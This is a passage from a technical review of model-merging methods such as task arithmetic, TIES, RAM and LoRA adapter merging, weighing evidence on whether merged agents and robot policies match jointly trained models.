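In an appendix, Yuan and colleagues argue that task arithmetic, TIES and DARE all shrink a unique change toward 1/N of its size. For task arithmetic, the shrinkage depends on λ, which they say developers typically set near 1/N to keep the shared weights under control. The formula doesn't require this, and their own search for the best setting included λ = 1. DARE has the same problem when followed by task arithmetic, because its rescaling only makes up for the entries it dropped.

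The argument is weakest for TIES, whose averaging step ignores zeros and so leaves both unique changes in the table at full size. Yuan and colleagues instead blame its fixed trimming rate. If TIES keeps the top 20% of every task vector, but the coding agent changed only 3.2% of its weights by a meaningful amount, then 84% of the entries kept for that agent are too small to be meaningful. Some of them may fall on weights that matter to another agent and be included in the average.

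If A in the example had moved the second weight by 0.000001, untrimmed TIES would average that with B's 0.6 and return 0.3. A change of -0.000001 would do no harm, because TIES would discard it for having the wrong sign. Accidental changes should therefore cause dilution only when they are nonzero, and then only about half the time. Yuan and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They tuned TIES with trimming rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, all well above the coding agent's 3.2%, so a lower rate might have removed much of the problem.

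RAM doesn't remove dilution completely either. Only 6.3% of the coding agent's changes were unique in the three-way comparison, so RAM averages the other 93.7% with changes from other agents. With so few unique changes, ρ is about 15, but RAM+ caps it at 2, which limits the compensation to a factor of 1.2.

### Merging adapters

A developer merging two LoRA adapters can add the products of their matrices or average the matrices themselves, and the results differ. To keep the algebra short, suppose the scaling constant α/r is 1. Adding the two updates gives

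B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ = [B₁ B₂] × [A₁ stacked on A₂].

The right-hand side is a single adapter with an inner dimension of 2r, so the rank of the sum is at most 2r. Two rank-16 adapters combine exactly into one of rank 32.

Averaging the factors instead gives

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂).

The correct average is ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). Averaging the factors separately reduces the coefficient on these two terms from ½ to ¼ and adds two cross terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁. In B₁A₂, for example, the input features that the second agent learned to detect drive the output changes that the first agent learned to make, a combination that neither training run produced.

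Both agents have rank-1 adapters if the four example weights are arranged in a matrix with the third and first weights in the top row and the second and fourth in the bottom row. Agent A's update is the column (1, 0) times the row (0.3, 0.4), and B's is the column (−0.1, 0.6) times the row (1, 0). Adding the updates gives the same sum as before, with rank 2. Averaging the columns and rows separately gives the column (0.45, 0.3) times the row (0.65, 0.2). In the original order, this merged change is (0.09, 0.195, 0.2925, 0.06), while the correct average is (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0), so the fourth weight changes even though neither agent changed it.

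The result also depends on how each adapter's scale is split between its column and its row, which is arbitrary. Halving agent A's column and doubling its row leaves the agent unchanged, but the factor average becomes (0.08, 0.24, 0.16, 0.12). Factor averaging is correct if the two adapters share one of their matrices. If A₁ = A₂ = A, for example, the four terms reduce to ½(B₁ + B₂)A, which is the average of the two weight changes.

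To apply TIES or RAM, a developer would multiply out each adapter and work on the full-size task vectors. RAM classes a weight as shared if several agents changed it, regardless of direction, and averages those changes. A product of two dense matrices changes nearly every weight in the adapted layers, so RAM would average most of each task vector. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* found that the weight changes of its two AppWorld specialists overlapped by 65%, although the vectors pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with a cosine of 0.06 to 0.10 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

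The paper's conclusion that TIES also comes close to plain averaging on these adapters fits RAM better than TIES. The specialists' weight changes had the same sign only about as often as chance would predict, so at roughly half of the shared weights that survive trimming, TIES keeps the larger change and discards the other.

### Why the models need a shared starting point

All of these rules assume that a given weight does the same job in every model. This generally isn't true of two networks trained from different random starting weights. In one, the first unit of a layer might respond to dates and the second to prices, while in the other the roles are reversed. Both networks work, but averaging their weights gives two units that each respond weakly to dates and prices.

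Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, provide a way to test whether two models are compatible. They blend the weights of the models in different proportions and measure the error E of each blend. The error barrier is

max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)], for α from 0 to 1.

Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is about zero, so that every blend works about as well as the originals. Averaging the two models gives the blend at α = ½.

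Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of identical image classifiers on the same data in different random orders, then blended each pair's weights. When they split the pair at the start of training, the error of the blends rose to the level of random guessing in every network except the smallest. When they trained one network for a while before splitting it into two copies, this rise in error disappeared. This took 3% of training for a small network, ResNet-20, and 20% for the larger ResNet-50. Early training apparently determines which solutions the network can reach, and the data order matters little after that.

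Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights share all of their pretraining. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found no barrier between two such image models. Models trained from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when both started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned models' weights were also much closer together, with a distance of 193 on one set of photographs, compared with 815 for the pair trained from scratch.

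Ilharco and colleagues therefore merged only models that shared an architecture and a pretrained starting point. Some newer methods reorder the units of separately trained networks so that they match before merging, but the five rules here do not.

Linear mode connectivity explains only part of why merging works. The experiments on it blended models trained for the same task, whereas the agents in a merge have learned different tasks. They also tested only points on the line between two models. Adding two task vectors at λ = 1 gives a model off that line, twice as far from the base model as the midpoint is.

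### When task vectors add cleanly

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, state what successful addition would mean. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ on input x, and suppose that each task has its own inputs, with no overlap. Task arithmetic works if

f(x; θ₀ + Σ α_s τ_s) = f(x; θ₀ + α_t τ_t) when x belongs to task t, and
f(x; θ₀ + Σ α_s τ_s) = f(x; θ₀) when x belongs to none of the tasks.

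The merged model should handle a booking request as if a developer had added only the booking vector, and an unrelated request as the base model would. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call the underlying property weight disentanglement, meaning that different directions in weight space control the model's behavior on different inputs.

Adding task vectors improves a model partly through changes in its output that are not proportional to the changes in its weights. An older explanation was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the output changes almost in proportion, so the effects of two task vectors add up. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Adding eight task vectors to the smallest version raised its average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%. Adding the same vectors to a strictly proportional approximation of the model gave an accuracy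 of only 57.1%.

They also compared the merged model's predictions with those of the separate specialists. The predictions agreed well near the base weights but diverged when the scale of the task vectors rose above 1. This fits Ilharco and colleagues' finding that higher learning rates during fine-tuning harm the merged model more than the individual ones.

Pretraining seems to create the property. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started every specialist from the same random weights instead of pretrained ones, the specialists averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but the model made by adding their task vectors scored 5.5%, about the same as an untrained network.

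The theory does little to help a developer predict whether two particular agents will merge successfully. Weight disentanglement is by definition equivalent to successful task arithmetic, so it describes the result more than the cause. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) makes the same criticism. The assumption of separate inputs is also doubtful for agents. A booking agent that works by writing code, like the AppWorld agent, would use many of the same commands as a coding agent and get many of the same error messages.

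Ilharco and colleagues suggested a more practical sign, which is that the task vectors are nearly perpendicular. Theirs were, and they speculated that this is why the vectors could be added with little interference. But A and B in the worked example are also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.10, and they still conflict on the third weight. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard merging badly damaged reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, even though their changes were sparse and nearly perpendicular. *Enough is as good as a feast* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2026), however, found that such models lose less in merging than supervised ones do.

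### The computing cost of a merge

None of these rules involves training. A merge reads the stored weights, does a little arithmetic on each one and writes a new file. Yu and colleagues merged models on ordinary processors, without graphics chips. In the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, RAM took 75 seconds to merge three 7-billion-weight agents, and the versions of TIES and DARE took more than 400 seconds. Even at a hundred operations per weight, such a merge would need about 7 × 10^11 operations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a declaration at 10^22 operations, more than ten billion times as many.

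Some related methods need slightly more computation. Fisher merging scales each agent's weight changes by an estimate of how much each weight matters to that agent. Making the estimate requires running the model on some examples and calculating gradients, but not updating any weights. Choosing the settings probably takes the most computation. Yuan and colleagues tried six scales and three trimming rates for TIES, which makes up to 18 candidate models, and finding the best one requires testing each on real agent tasks.

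## Do merged agents perform as well as one agent trained on everything?

Two experiments from 2026 compared merged agents with a single agent trained on all the same data, and in both the main scores were about equal. One covered five domains with a 4-billion-weight model. The other used an 8-billion-weight model on AppWorld, with so few test tasks that it could have missed a fairly large difference. Merged agents kept most of what each specialist agent had learned under the better merging rules, but often lost between a quarter and two-thirds of it under the simplest ones.

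Most of the starting models could use tools fairly well before anyone trained the specialists, so the results are better evidence that merging can combine agentic skills than that it can give them to a model that has none.

### Agents from three research groups

Yuan and colleagues tested RAM on the three Qwen2.5-7B agents whose weight changes they had compared. CURE writes programs and tests for them, ToolRL selects and calls software functions, and MemAgent answers questions about very long documents. On twelve tests, four for each kind of task, the base model averaged 48.70 and MemAgent, the best single specialist, averaged 57.77. Merging the three agents by task arithmetic raised the average to 58.28. RAM raised it to 64.82, and RAM+, the variant that enlarges the changes unique to one agent, raised it to 66.55.

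MemAgent's average is easy to beat because nobody trained it to call functions. A stricter comparison scores each specialist only on its own four tests. The specialists then average 64.43. RAM scores about the same, RAM+ scores 2.1 points higher, and task arithmetic scores about 6 points lower.

| Domain (average of four tests) | Base model | Its own specialist | Task arithmetic | RAM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
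| Coding | 32.3 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 42.8 |
| Tool use | 55.2 | 73.6 | 61.6 | 77.1 |
| Memory | 58.6 | 78.9 | 71.1 | 79.7 |

RAM+'s lead depends on very few tasks. Its biggest advantage is on a set of requests from real users that need several function calls at once, where it scored 70.83 and ToolRL scored 58.33. Every score on this test is a multiple of 1/24, which implies that the test has 24 tasks and that RAM+ solved 17 and ToolRL 14. Each test counts for a twelfth of the average, so those three extra tasks account for half of RAM+'s 2.1-point lead. An appendix to the same paper instead gives RAM+ a score of 66.67 on this test, or 16 tasks. Yuan and colleagues also chose the scaling constant for RAM+ by comparing results on these same twelve tests, which probably inflates its scores a little.

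The appendix has larger sets of tests, and on those each specialist beats both RAM and RAM+ in its own domain. The gaps are small:

| Domain | Base model | Its own specialist | RAM+ | Share of the specialist's gain kept by RAM+ | Share kept by task arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (16 scores) | 41.08 | 50.92 | 49.04 | 81% | 76% |
| Tool use (13 scores) | 66.34 | 77.74 | 77.45 | 97% | 57% |
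| Memory (13 scores) | 50.06 | 78.36 | 77.57 | 97% | 59% |

Results on the larger sets support the claim that RAM+ produces a single model of the original size that comes close to three specialists. Yuan and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the merged model is better than the specialists in their own domains. RAM+ does much better than task arithmetic on tool use and memory, but not on coding.

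Coding may lose the most because training changed only 3.2% of the coding agent's weights, against 46.2% for the tool-use agent and 54.3% for the memory agent, and RAM averages nearly all of the coding agent's changes with changes from the other two. This loss doesn't show up on the four coding tests in the main comparison because the agents score about the same on them. MemAgent, which wasn't trained to write code in this comparison, averaged 40.8, against 40.7 for the coding specialist.

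Merging the agents two at a time gave similar results. RAM+ scored between 0.4 points below and 2.9 points above the two specialists on their own tests.

These tests mostly measure parts of agentic skill. For example, the test program scores a function call by comparing its structure with that of the expected call. None of the twelve tests resembles the Lisbon booking, where the agent has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier actions. The experiment also has no jointly trained model. Yuan and colleagues consider joint reinforcement learning impractical because a developer would have to run the environments and reward programs for every domain at once.

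### Five domains, trained together or merged

Joint training was practical at a smaller scale. In *To Mix or To Merge*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion weights, on 14.1 million worked examples. They then used reinforcement learning to train five specialists from the fine-tuned model, one each in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks. Each specialist trained for 400 steps, with 128 tasks per step and 16 attempts at each task. The agent specialist practiced on 10,229 workplace-assistant tasks in an interactive environment.

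They then merged the five specialists in several ways. They also trained one joint model from the same starting point for 1,000 steps on a mixture of all five datasets. Nine tests covered the five domains. The agent test was version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL v3), which added multi-turn tasks.

| Model | BFCL v3 | Average of all nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, before reinforcement learning | 50.05 | 47.96 |
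| Agent specialist | 59.14 | 51.43 |
| Five specialists, plain averaging | 53.17 | 53.74 |
| Five specialists, TIES | 61.73 | 61.00 |
| Joint training | 60.74 | 61.18 |

The mathematics, coding, science and instruction specialists all scored between 49.56 and 50.64 on BFCL v3, almost exactly where they started, so training in those domains had little effect on tool use. Nearly all of the merged model's improvement in tool use must therefore have come from the agent specialist's run, although the other specialists may have helped a little once merged. That run took 2,271 GPU hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor), or 14% of the total for the five specialists.

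The TIES merge's 1-point lead over joint training on BFCL v3 is too small to mean much, since Wang and colleagues report only one model of each kind. Over all nine tests, joint training is ahead by 0.2 points. The five specialists would average 60.18 if each were used only on its own tests, so neither way of combining the domains lowered the overall average. Scores did fall on some individual tests, such as one coding test where the coding specialist scored 65.00, the joint model 63.21 and the TIES merge 60.84.

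Plain averaging did much worse, keeping only 34% of the agent specialist's improvement on BFCL v3, as one would expect from a rule that divides each specialist's changes by five. The choice among the other rules mattered little, since with and without DARE they averaged between 60.22 and 61.00 over the nine tests. Wang and colleagues picked TIES because it had the highest average on these same tests, but the range is so narrow that this can't have exaggerated the result by much.

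None of these models was an especially strong agent. The developer's own finished version of Qwen3-4B scored 65.90 on BFCL v3, about 4 points above the best merge, though it was well behind across the nine tests combined.

### What joint training costs

The joint model took 10,051 GPU hours to train, 63.7% of the 15,779 that the five specialists took together. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage of joint training. But the joint run had only 1,000 steps, against 2,000 for the specialists combined, and each joint step used more GPU hours than the average specialist step (about 10.1 against 7.9).

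The joint run scored 1.6 points higher than the agent specialist on BFCL v3. The specialist made 819,200 attempts at agent tasks, while the joint run made only about 240,000 if it drew on the five datasets in proportion to their size. Either practice in the other domains made up for the missing attempts, or the specialist had already learned most of what it could and its later attempts added little. The specialist's score after about 120 steps would help decide between these explanations.

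*Train Together or Merge Later?* (2026), a study of robot policies, compares the two approaches using more equal amounts of training. The jointly trained policy gets 600 steps of reinforcement learning, and the separate policies for 18 tasks get 610 steps in total.

Which approach takes less compute depends on what a developer already has. On these figures, joint training takes less for someone starting from nothing. Someone who already had the other four specialists could add the agent domain for 2,271 GPU hours plus a merge that takes minutes, instead of using 10,051 GPU hours for a new joint run. A developer with an existing joint model could also train it further on agent tasks, at the risk of weakening its other skills. Publicly released agents make it easy to reuse existing specialists in a merge, as in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, which used three such agents.

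### Differences behind equal scores

A merged model and a jointly trained one can have similar average scores but solve different problems. Wang and colleagues compared the problems each model had learned to solve since the common starting point with those that at least one specialist had learned to solve. In most domains, the TIES merge matched the specialists more closely than the joint model did. Merging mostly passes on skills the specialists already had, while joint training leads to a somewhat different set.

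The merged model was also better than the joint model at checking its own work. Wang and colleagues showed each model its own answers to problems in mathematics, coding, science and instruction following, together with the full reasoning, and had it judge whether they were right. The starting model averaged 83.3 and the TIES merge 82.3. The joint model averaged 58.1, and scored only 27.5 on instruction following. The agent specialist did best, with 91.1, perhaps because an agent constantly has to notice whether its last action worked.

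Wang and colleagues attribute the joint model's poor result to conflicts between the domains during training. But the joint run was also two and a half times as long as any specialist's, and they found that models with higher task scores generally became worse at this kind of checking. Testing a joint model stopped after 400 steps would show whether mixing the domains or training for longer caused the poor result.

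Merging specialists can also help in one domain and hurt in another, depending on the pair. When Wang and colleagues merged the coding specialist with the agent specialist alone, its scores on two versions of a coding benchmark rose by 1.5 and 4.0 points. Merging it with the mathematics specialist lowered them by 4.6 and 1.7. Their explanation is that a specialist helps on a given kind of problem, such as coding, if its outputs on those problems are already close to the merged model's. This fits the pairs they tested, but a developer can measure this similarity only after making the merge.

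### Merged adapters on AppWorld

AppWorld is a better test of agentic skill because the agent has to complete whole tasks in simulated apps. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon used the same method to train three rank-16 adapters on Qwen3-8B: one specialist on tasks of difficulty 1, another on tasks of difficulty 2, and a joint adapter on both. McClendon then merged the two specialists and tested the merged and original adapters on 168 new tasks, including 63 of difficulty 3. An agent completes a task only if it passes all of the task's hidden checks, and its partial-credit score is the share of checks it passes.

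| Model | Tasks completed | Share of 168 | Mean partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11 | 6.6% | not available |
| Difficulty-1 specialist | 21 | 12.5% | 0.379 |
| Difficulty-2 specialist | 23 | 13.7% | 0.523 |
| TIES merge | 24 | 14.3% | 0.446 |
| RAM+ merge | 26 | 15.5% | 0.459 |
| Joint training | 27 | 16.1% | 0.539 |

Joint training beat the RAM+ merge by one task, of difficulty 3. This is effectively a tie, but the comparison is very imprecise. The two models completed only 13 of the same tasks, while joint training completed 14 that the merge did not and the merge completed 13 that joint training did not. For a statistically significant difference, one model would have had to win at least 20 of the 27 tasks that only one model completed, a lead of 13 tasks or about 8 percentage points. The merge could have lost half of the joint model's score without the test reliably detecting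 it. McClendon therefore describes the models as indistinguishable at this resolution and does not claim that they are equivalent.

The specialists also had similar skills. On the 57 tasks of difficulty 1, the difficulty-1 specialist completed 18 and the difficulty-2 specialist completed 17. Both had trained on the same apps and the same kind of request. Merging them is probably easier than merging a booking agent with one that repairs software, and there is less to gain from it.

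Joint training did better on the partial-credit scores, which are more sensitive. It scored 0.08 higher than the RAM+ merge, a gap that is unlikely to arise from the choice of test tasks alone (p = 0.005). The difficulty-2 specialist also beat both merges, which scored close to 0.451, the average of the two specialists' scores.

McClendon warns against concluding that merging loses skill, partly because the ranking changes with the measure. The difficulty-2 specialist earned more partial credit than the merges but completed fewer tasks. This objection is fairly weak, since the specialist was behind by only one task in one case and three in the other, which could easily be chance. Partial credit is also what all three adapters were trained to increase. A better reason for caution is that each model was trained only once. The statistical test accounts for chance in the choice of tasks, but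 a second joint run with a different random seed might have scored 0.08 lower. The experiment gives some evidence that merging slightly reduced partial credit and no evidence that it reduced the number of completed tasks.

These results come from weak agents at the start of their training. Each run lasted about ten iterations on six small graphics processors, and the specialists' rewards fell sharply after the fifth iteration. Chen and colleagues' 32-billion-weight agent, trained with the same algorithm for far longer, completed 71.3% of the standard AppWorld tasks. The smaller experiment can't show whether merging would still perform as well as joint training in agents that capable.

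### Nearly perpendicular task vectors

McClendon attributes the tie to the two specialists' task vectors being nearly perpendicular. Their cosine is at most 0.10, which means an angle of about 84 degrees or more.

This affects sums and averages differently. For N task vectors of equal length, each pair with cosine c, the share of each specialist's change that remains along its own direction is

1 + (N − 1)c for the sum, and [1 + (N − 1)c]/N for the average.

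With two specialists and c = 0.10, the sum keeps 110% of each change and the average keeps 55%. Task arithmetic at full scale therefore suits nearly perpendicular vectors, while averaging dilutes them. For the five specialists of Wang and colleagues, the formula predicts that averaging keeps 20% of each change if c = 0 and 28% if c = 0.10. Plain averaging kept 34% of the agent specialist's gain in test scores, so the geometry explains most of the loss, although scores need not change in proportion to the weights.

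A cosine of 0.10 is much larger than chance would produce in a space with billions of dimensions. McClendon found that pairs of random adapters of the same shape had cosines below 0.0001. Two stages of the same training run, by contrast, had a cosine of about 0.8. The cosine between the specialists rose from 0.002 after the first iteration to 0.103 after the ninth, while their task vectors became about four times as long. The two runs were apparently learning something in common, but most of each run's weight change was not shared.

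Comparing two runs on exactly the same tasks would make the low cosine easier to interpret. An adapter's matrix A starts from random numbers, and two runs that start from different ones could produce nearly perpendicular task vectors even when they teach the same skill. The low cosine would then reflect the random start as much as the difference between the tasks. Until someone makes that comparison, an inspector should not take nearly perpendicular task vectors as a sign that two training runs taught different things.

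Wang and colleagues, who don't mention using adapters, found a similar pattern. In the layer they examined, training in each domain changed about 30% of the weights. Roughly 64% of the weights that changed in one domain also changed in another, compared with the 30% expected by chance. The cosines between domains were positive but modest, and higher among mathematics, coding and science than between those domains and agent tasks. Small differences between domains may not be real, because they compressed each vector to 256 random dimensions before computing the cosines, which by itself introduces errors of about 0.06 in a single cosine.

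Researchers disagree about how much the cosine matters for merging. McClendon cites one study in which raising the cosine made the merged model collapse, with each specialist's performance held constant. Another study found that cosines only weakly predicted how much merging would help, because two vectors can be nearly perpendicular overall and still interfere in the few directions that matter most.

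### Agents that companies built by merging

At least two companies have used merging for large agents that operate computers and phones through the screen. ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 has 230 billion weights, with 23 billion active at a time. According to *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), ByteDance started from one supervised model and ran separate reinforcement learning for finding information on the web, general web tasks, browser games, and working with tools such as a terminal. It then took a weighted average of the resulting models, with coefficients that add up to 1.

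ByteDance had considered joint training the natural approach but decided against it. The domains differ so much in possible actions and episode length that large-scale joint training was unstable and too expensive. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes the merged model as almost as good as the best specialist in each domain, but it gives no scores for the specialists. The final agent scored 73.3% on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, and 47.5% on OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks. Those scores show that a merged model can be a capable agent, but not how much performance was lost in merging.

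ByteDance also tried a limited form of joint training, in which one model learned to find information through two interfaces. One interface was restricted to the screen, and the other also allowed direct use of files, a terminal and other tools. This hybrid model got half as much practice with each interface as models trained on just one. It still beat the screen-only model on screen-only tasks, so what it had learned with the more powerful interface carried over. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* concludes that merging takes fewer resources and hybrid training transfers skill better. The evidence for better transfer is indirect, because ByteDance compared the hybrid model with single-interface models and not with a merge of them.

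*UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the missing scores for a similar agent from Ant Group. The team trained one specialist to locate the right element on a screen, one for websites and one for phones, then merged the three with TIES at three model sizes. ScreenSpot-Pro tests locating elements, and AndroidWorld tests phone use.

| Model size (weights) | ScreenSpot-Pro, specialist | ScreenSpot-Pro, merged | AndroidWorld, specialist | AndroidWorld, merged |
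|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 59.0 | 57.7 | 59.8 | 55.6 |
| 8 billion | 70.0 | 68.4 | 72.7 | 73.7 |
| 30 billion | 71.0 | 69.6 | 75.5 | 77.6 |

Merging lowered ScreenSpot-Pro scores by 1.3 to 1.6 points at every model size, so this small loss is probably real. On AndroidWorld, the smallest model lost 4.2 points, or about five tasks, while the larger ones gained about one and two tasks. That could mean that larger models merge better, but differences of this size on 116 tasks are weak evidence. Gao and colleagues suggest that the largest model benefited from the other specialists' knowledge, which is possible, but the evidence for it is weak for the same reason.

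For the largest model, they also tried a weighted average like ByteDance's. It lost 2.9 points on ScreenSpot-Pro and 2.3 on AndroidWorld. Measured from the model's scores before reinforcement learning, the weighted average kept 50% and 73% of the two specialists' gains, much more than the 34% in the five-domain experiment. Averaging fewer specialists helps, and the website and phone specialists also share many actions, so some of their changes may reinforce each other. The same may be true of UI-TARS-2, which would make ByteDance's description of its merge more plausible.

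Neither company compared its merged agent with a jointly trained one. Gao and colleagues say that merging avoids the computation needed to train a multi-task model from scratch, but they give no figures for it. Their scores also leave out the website specialist, so readers can't tell how much of its skill the merged agent kept.

### What the models could do before the specialists

In several of these experiments, much of the final skill came from the common starting point. Wang and colleagues' 14.1 million supervised examples included 335,122 agent conversations (2.4%). This supervised stage raised the BFCL v3 score from 29.73 to 50.05, and reinforcement learning and merging then added less than 12 points. The other supervised examples presumably helped too, for instance by teaching the model to follow instructions.

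For UI-Venus-1.5, how much each training stage contributed depended on the size of the model. On AndroidWorld, the supervised stage of 10 billion tokens raised the 30-billion-weight model from 54.3% to 67.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised the phone specialist to 75.5%. The 2-billion-weight model rose only from 36.4% to 39.0% in the supervised stage, then gained more than 20 points from reinforcement learning. A small model can therefore get most of its gain in agentic skill from the later training, and here about 80% of that later gain remained after the merge.

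The AppWorld experiment had the weakest starting point. Qwen3-8B completed 6.6% of the tasks without further training, and the better merge raised this to only 15.5%.

An accurate declaration of the starting model would have listed its training on agent conversations in the five-domain experiment and on interface data for UI-Venus-1.5. It would not have listed the reinforcement learning that supplied the rest of the skill.

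## When does merging fail?

Merging can destroy a skill completely. In one experiment, four specialist robot models each succeeded at most of their own tasks, but the merged model succeeded at none. In another, two models had each improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning, but the merged model was worse at it than their base model. The kind of training seems to matter less than whether the specialists share a starting point, learned clearly different tasks, and kept the skills the others rely on.

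A failed merge is often easy to notice. *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic* (2026) describes repetition and incoherent output as typical symptoms. But the merged model can also lose one skill and keep the rest, which a developer would discover only by testing for that skill.

### Robot specialists that merge to zero

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *MergeVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate specialist model for each of the four parts of LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. Each part has ten tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each task. They then merged the four specialists by task arithmetic.

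| Design | Specialists on their own tasks | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (7 billion weights) | 76.5% | 0% |
| OpenVLA with task masks | 76.5% | 62.4% |
| VLA-Adapter (0.68 billion weights) | 98.5% | 0% |
| VLA-Adapter with task masks | 98.5% | 0% |
| VLA-Adapter with task masks and separate final blocks | 98.5% | 23.1% |
| MergeVLA with task masks and separate final blocks | 96.7% | 89.7% |

Training had narrowed the specialists severely before anyone merged them. Each scored 0% on the parts of LIBERO that it had not trained on.

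A task mask switches off, for one task at a time, the merged changes that came mainly from other specialists. It keeps a weight's merged change for task t only if

|τ_t| > λ|τ_merged − τ_t|, with λ = 0.6.

In the earlier worked example, the changes for agents A and B sum to (0.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0). A's mask keeps the first and third weights, and B's mask keeps only the second.

The masks raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0% to 62.4%, which is good evidence that the other specialists' changes caused the failure. OpenVLA has no separate module for movement, so diverging adapters in the language model were enough to make it fail completely. Fu and colleagues also found that about 75% of the weights were kept by exactly one mask. This alone would not prove a conflict, because RAM merges language agents fairly well by treating changes unique to one agent as harmless to the others.

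VLA-Adapter has a second problem. Its "action expert", the module that turns the language model's output into movements, is trained from scratch for each specialist. These modules were fairly similar across specialists in their early blocks but very different in the last ones. Fu and colleagues blame the module's self-attention layers, which pass task-specific differences from block to block and amplify them. Their redesign, MergeVLA, removes these layers and changes a gate so that signals from the language model always get through. With the same masks and separate final blocks, the new design scored 89.7% and the old one 23.1%, so most of the improvement came from the redesign. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

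The best version, which uses TIES, reached 90.2%. It stores a mask and a final block for each task and uses the first camera image to choose which set to use, so it is not a single merged model in the usual sense. When Fu and colleagues based this choice on a less informative internal signal, success on one part of LIBERO fell from 98.8% to 0%. An inspector would find extra files and a selection step alongside the merged weights.

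The approach also worked on a real robot arm, where the TIES version matched the specialists' 90% success rate over three tasks with 20 attempts each. Merging specialists for three different robots was harder. When the final two network blocks were kept separate, the merged model never handed a block from one arm to the other, while the specialist succeeded 46% of the time. Keeping three network blocks separate raised the merged model's success rate to 38%.

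### Blending a robot policy with its own starting point

Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, a paper at ICLR 2026, found that merging can make a robot policy more reliable. They combined a fine-tuned policy with the pretrained policy it came from:

θ = (1 − α)θ_pretrained + αθ_fine-tuned.

Blending a policy's pretrained and fine-tuned weights is the same as shrinking one task vector by a factor of α. Researchers fine-tuned a general robot policy to wipe a whiteboard, using about 50 demonstrations, and to put plates in a drying rack, using about 100. Ordinary fine-tuning gave success rates of 70% to 80% in the setting of the demonstrations, but only 30% to 50% on average with new objects, backgrounds or camera angles. In new settings, the blended policies succeeded more than 60% of the time with the plates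 and nearly 80% with the whiteboard. They also did as well as the pretrained policy on 44 other real-world tasks.

This result is compatible with the failures in *MergeVLA*, because a blend contains only one task vector and so has no second specialist to interfere with it. The pretrained policy also already had broad robot skills that blending could recover. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues found that blending helped more in new settings when the pretrained policy had been trained on more robot data.

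Blending can also fail by diluting the new skill. In LIBERO, policies too close to the pretrained weights almost never succeeded, because they kept too little of that skill. A plain average of four specialists keeps only a quarter of each one's change, which might be too little for a robot even if the other specialists did no harm. However, dilution is unlikely to explain the zeros in *MergeVLA*, because it added the task vectors at full scale by default.

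Yadav, Zhou and colleagues also taught one policy both skills in sequence. They fine-tuned it on plates, blended it with the original, fine-tuned the result on the whiteboard and blended again. The final policy did both tasks better than one trained in the same order without blending. This method avoids combining independently trained specialists, but each new skill requires another training run starting from the latest weights.

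### Models collected from the public

A developer who downloads models from the internet can't control how they were trained. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested merging such models more or less at random. They chose four base models of 3 to 8 billion weights and twelve public fine-tuned versions of each. They merged 2 to 12 versions at a time, using 15 random selections for most group sizes, and tested the results on 16 standard benchmarks.

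The table gives the average change from the base model in percentage points.

| Method | 2 models merged | 12 models merged |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −5.36 |

Model Stock pulls the average back toward the base model when the versions disagree. TSV-Merge and Iso-C modify the main directions of the weight changes, and Iso-C makes them all equally strong. Both methods moved the merged model much further from the base model than the other methods in the table, and this larger shift coincided with the loss of accuracy.

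Hitit and colleagues conclude that only task arithmetic reliably helps, but their software divided the summed task vectors by the number of models, which is plain averaging as defined earlier. If the twelve task vectors have equal length and are perpendicular, averaging leaves 8% of each model's change, and the merged change is 29% as long as a single one. The merge therefore stays close to the base model. When they turned off the division, accuracy fell quickly as the scale increased.

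The one-point gain is real, but it is weak evidence that merging keeps specialized skills. Only a quarter of the fine-tuned versions beat their own base model on these benchmarks. Some versions, such as II-Search-4B and TxAgent, were built for search or tool use, but none of the 16 benchmarks tests whether a model can act. Averaging away 92% of such a model's change from its base would probably remove most of its agentic skill without affecting the reported score much.

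A team that trains specialists for merging can avoid many of these problems by starting them all from the same weights, giving each a separate domain, and using the same prompt format and training method. The public versions had overlapping and sometimes opposite aims. For example, one group included both a model trained for safety and another modified to stop refusing requests.

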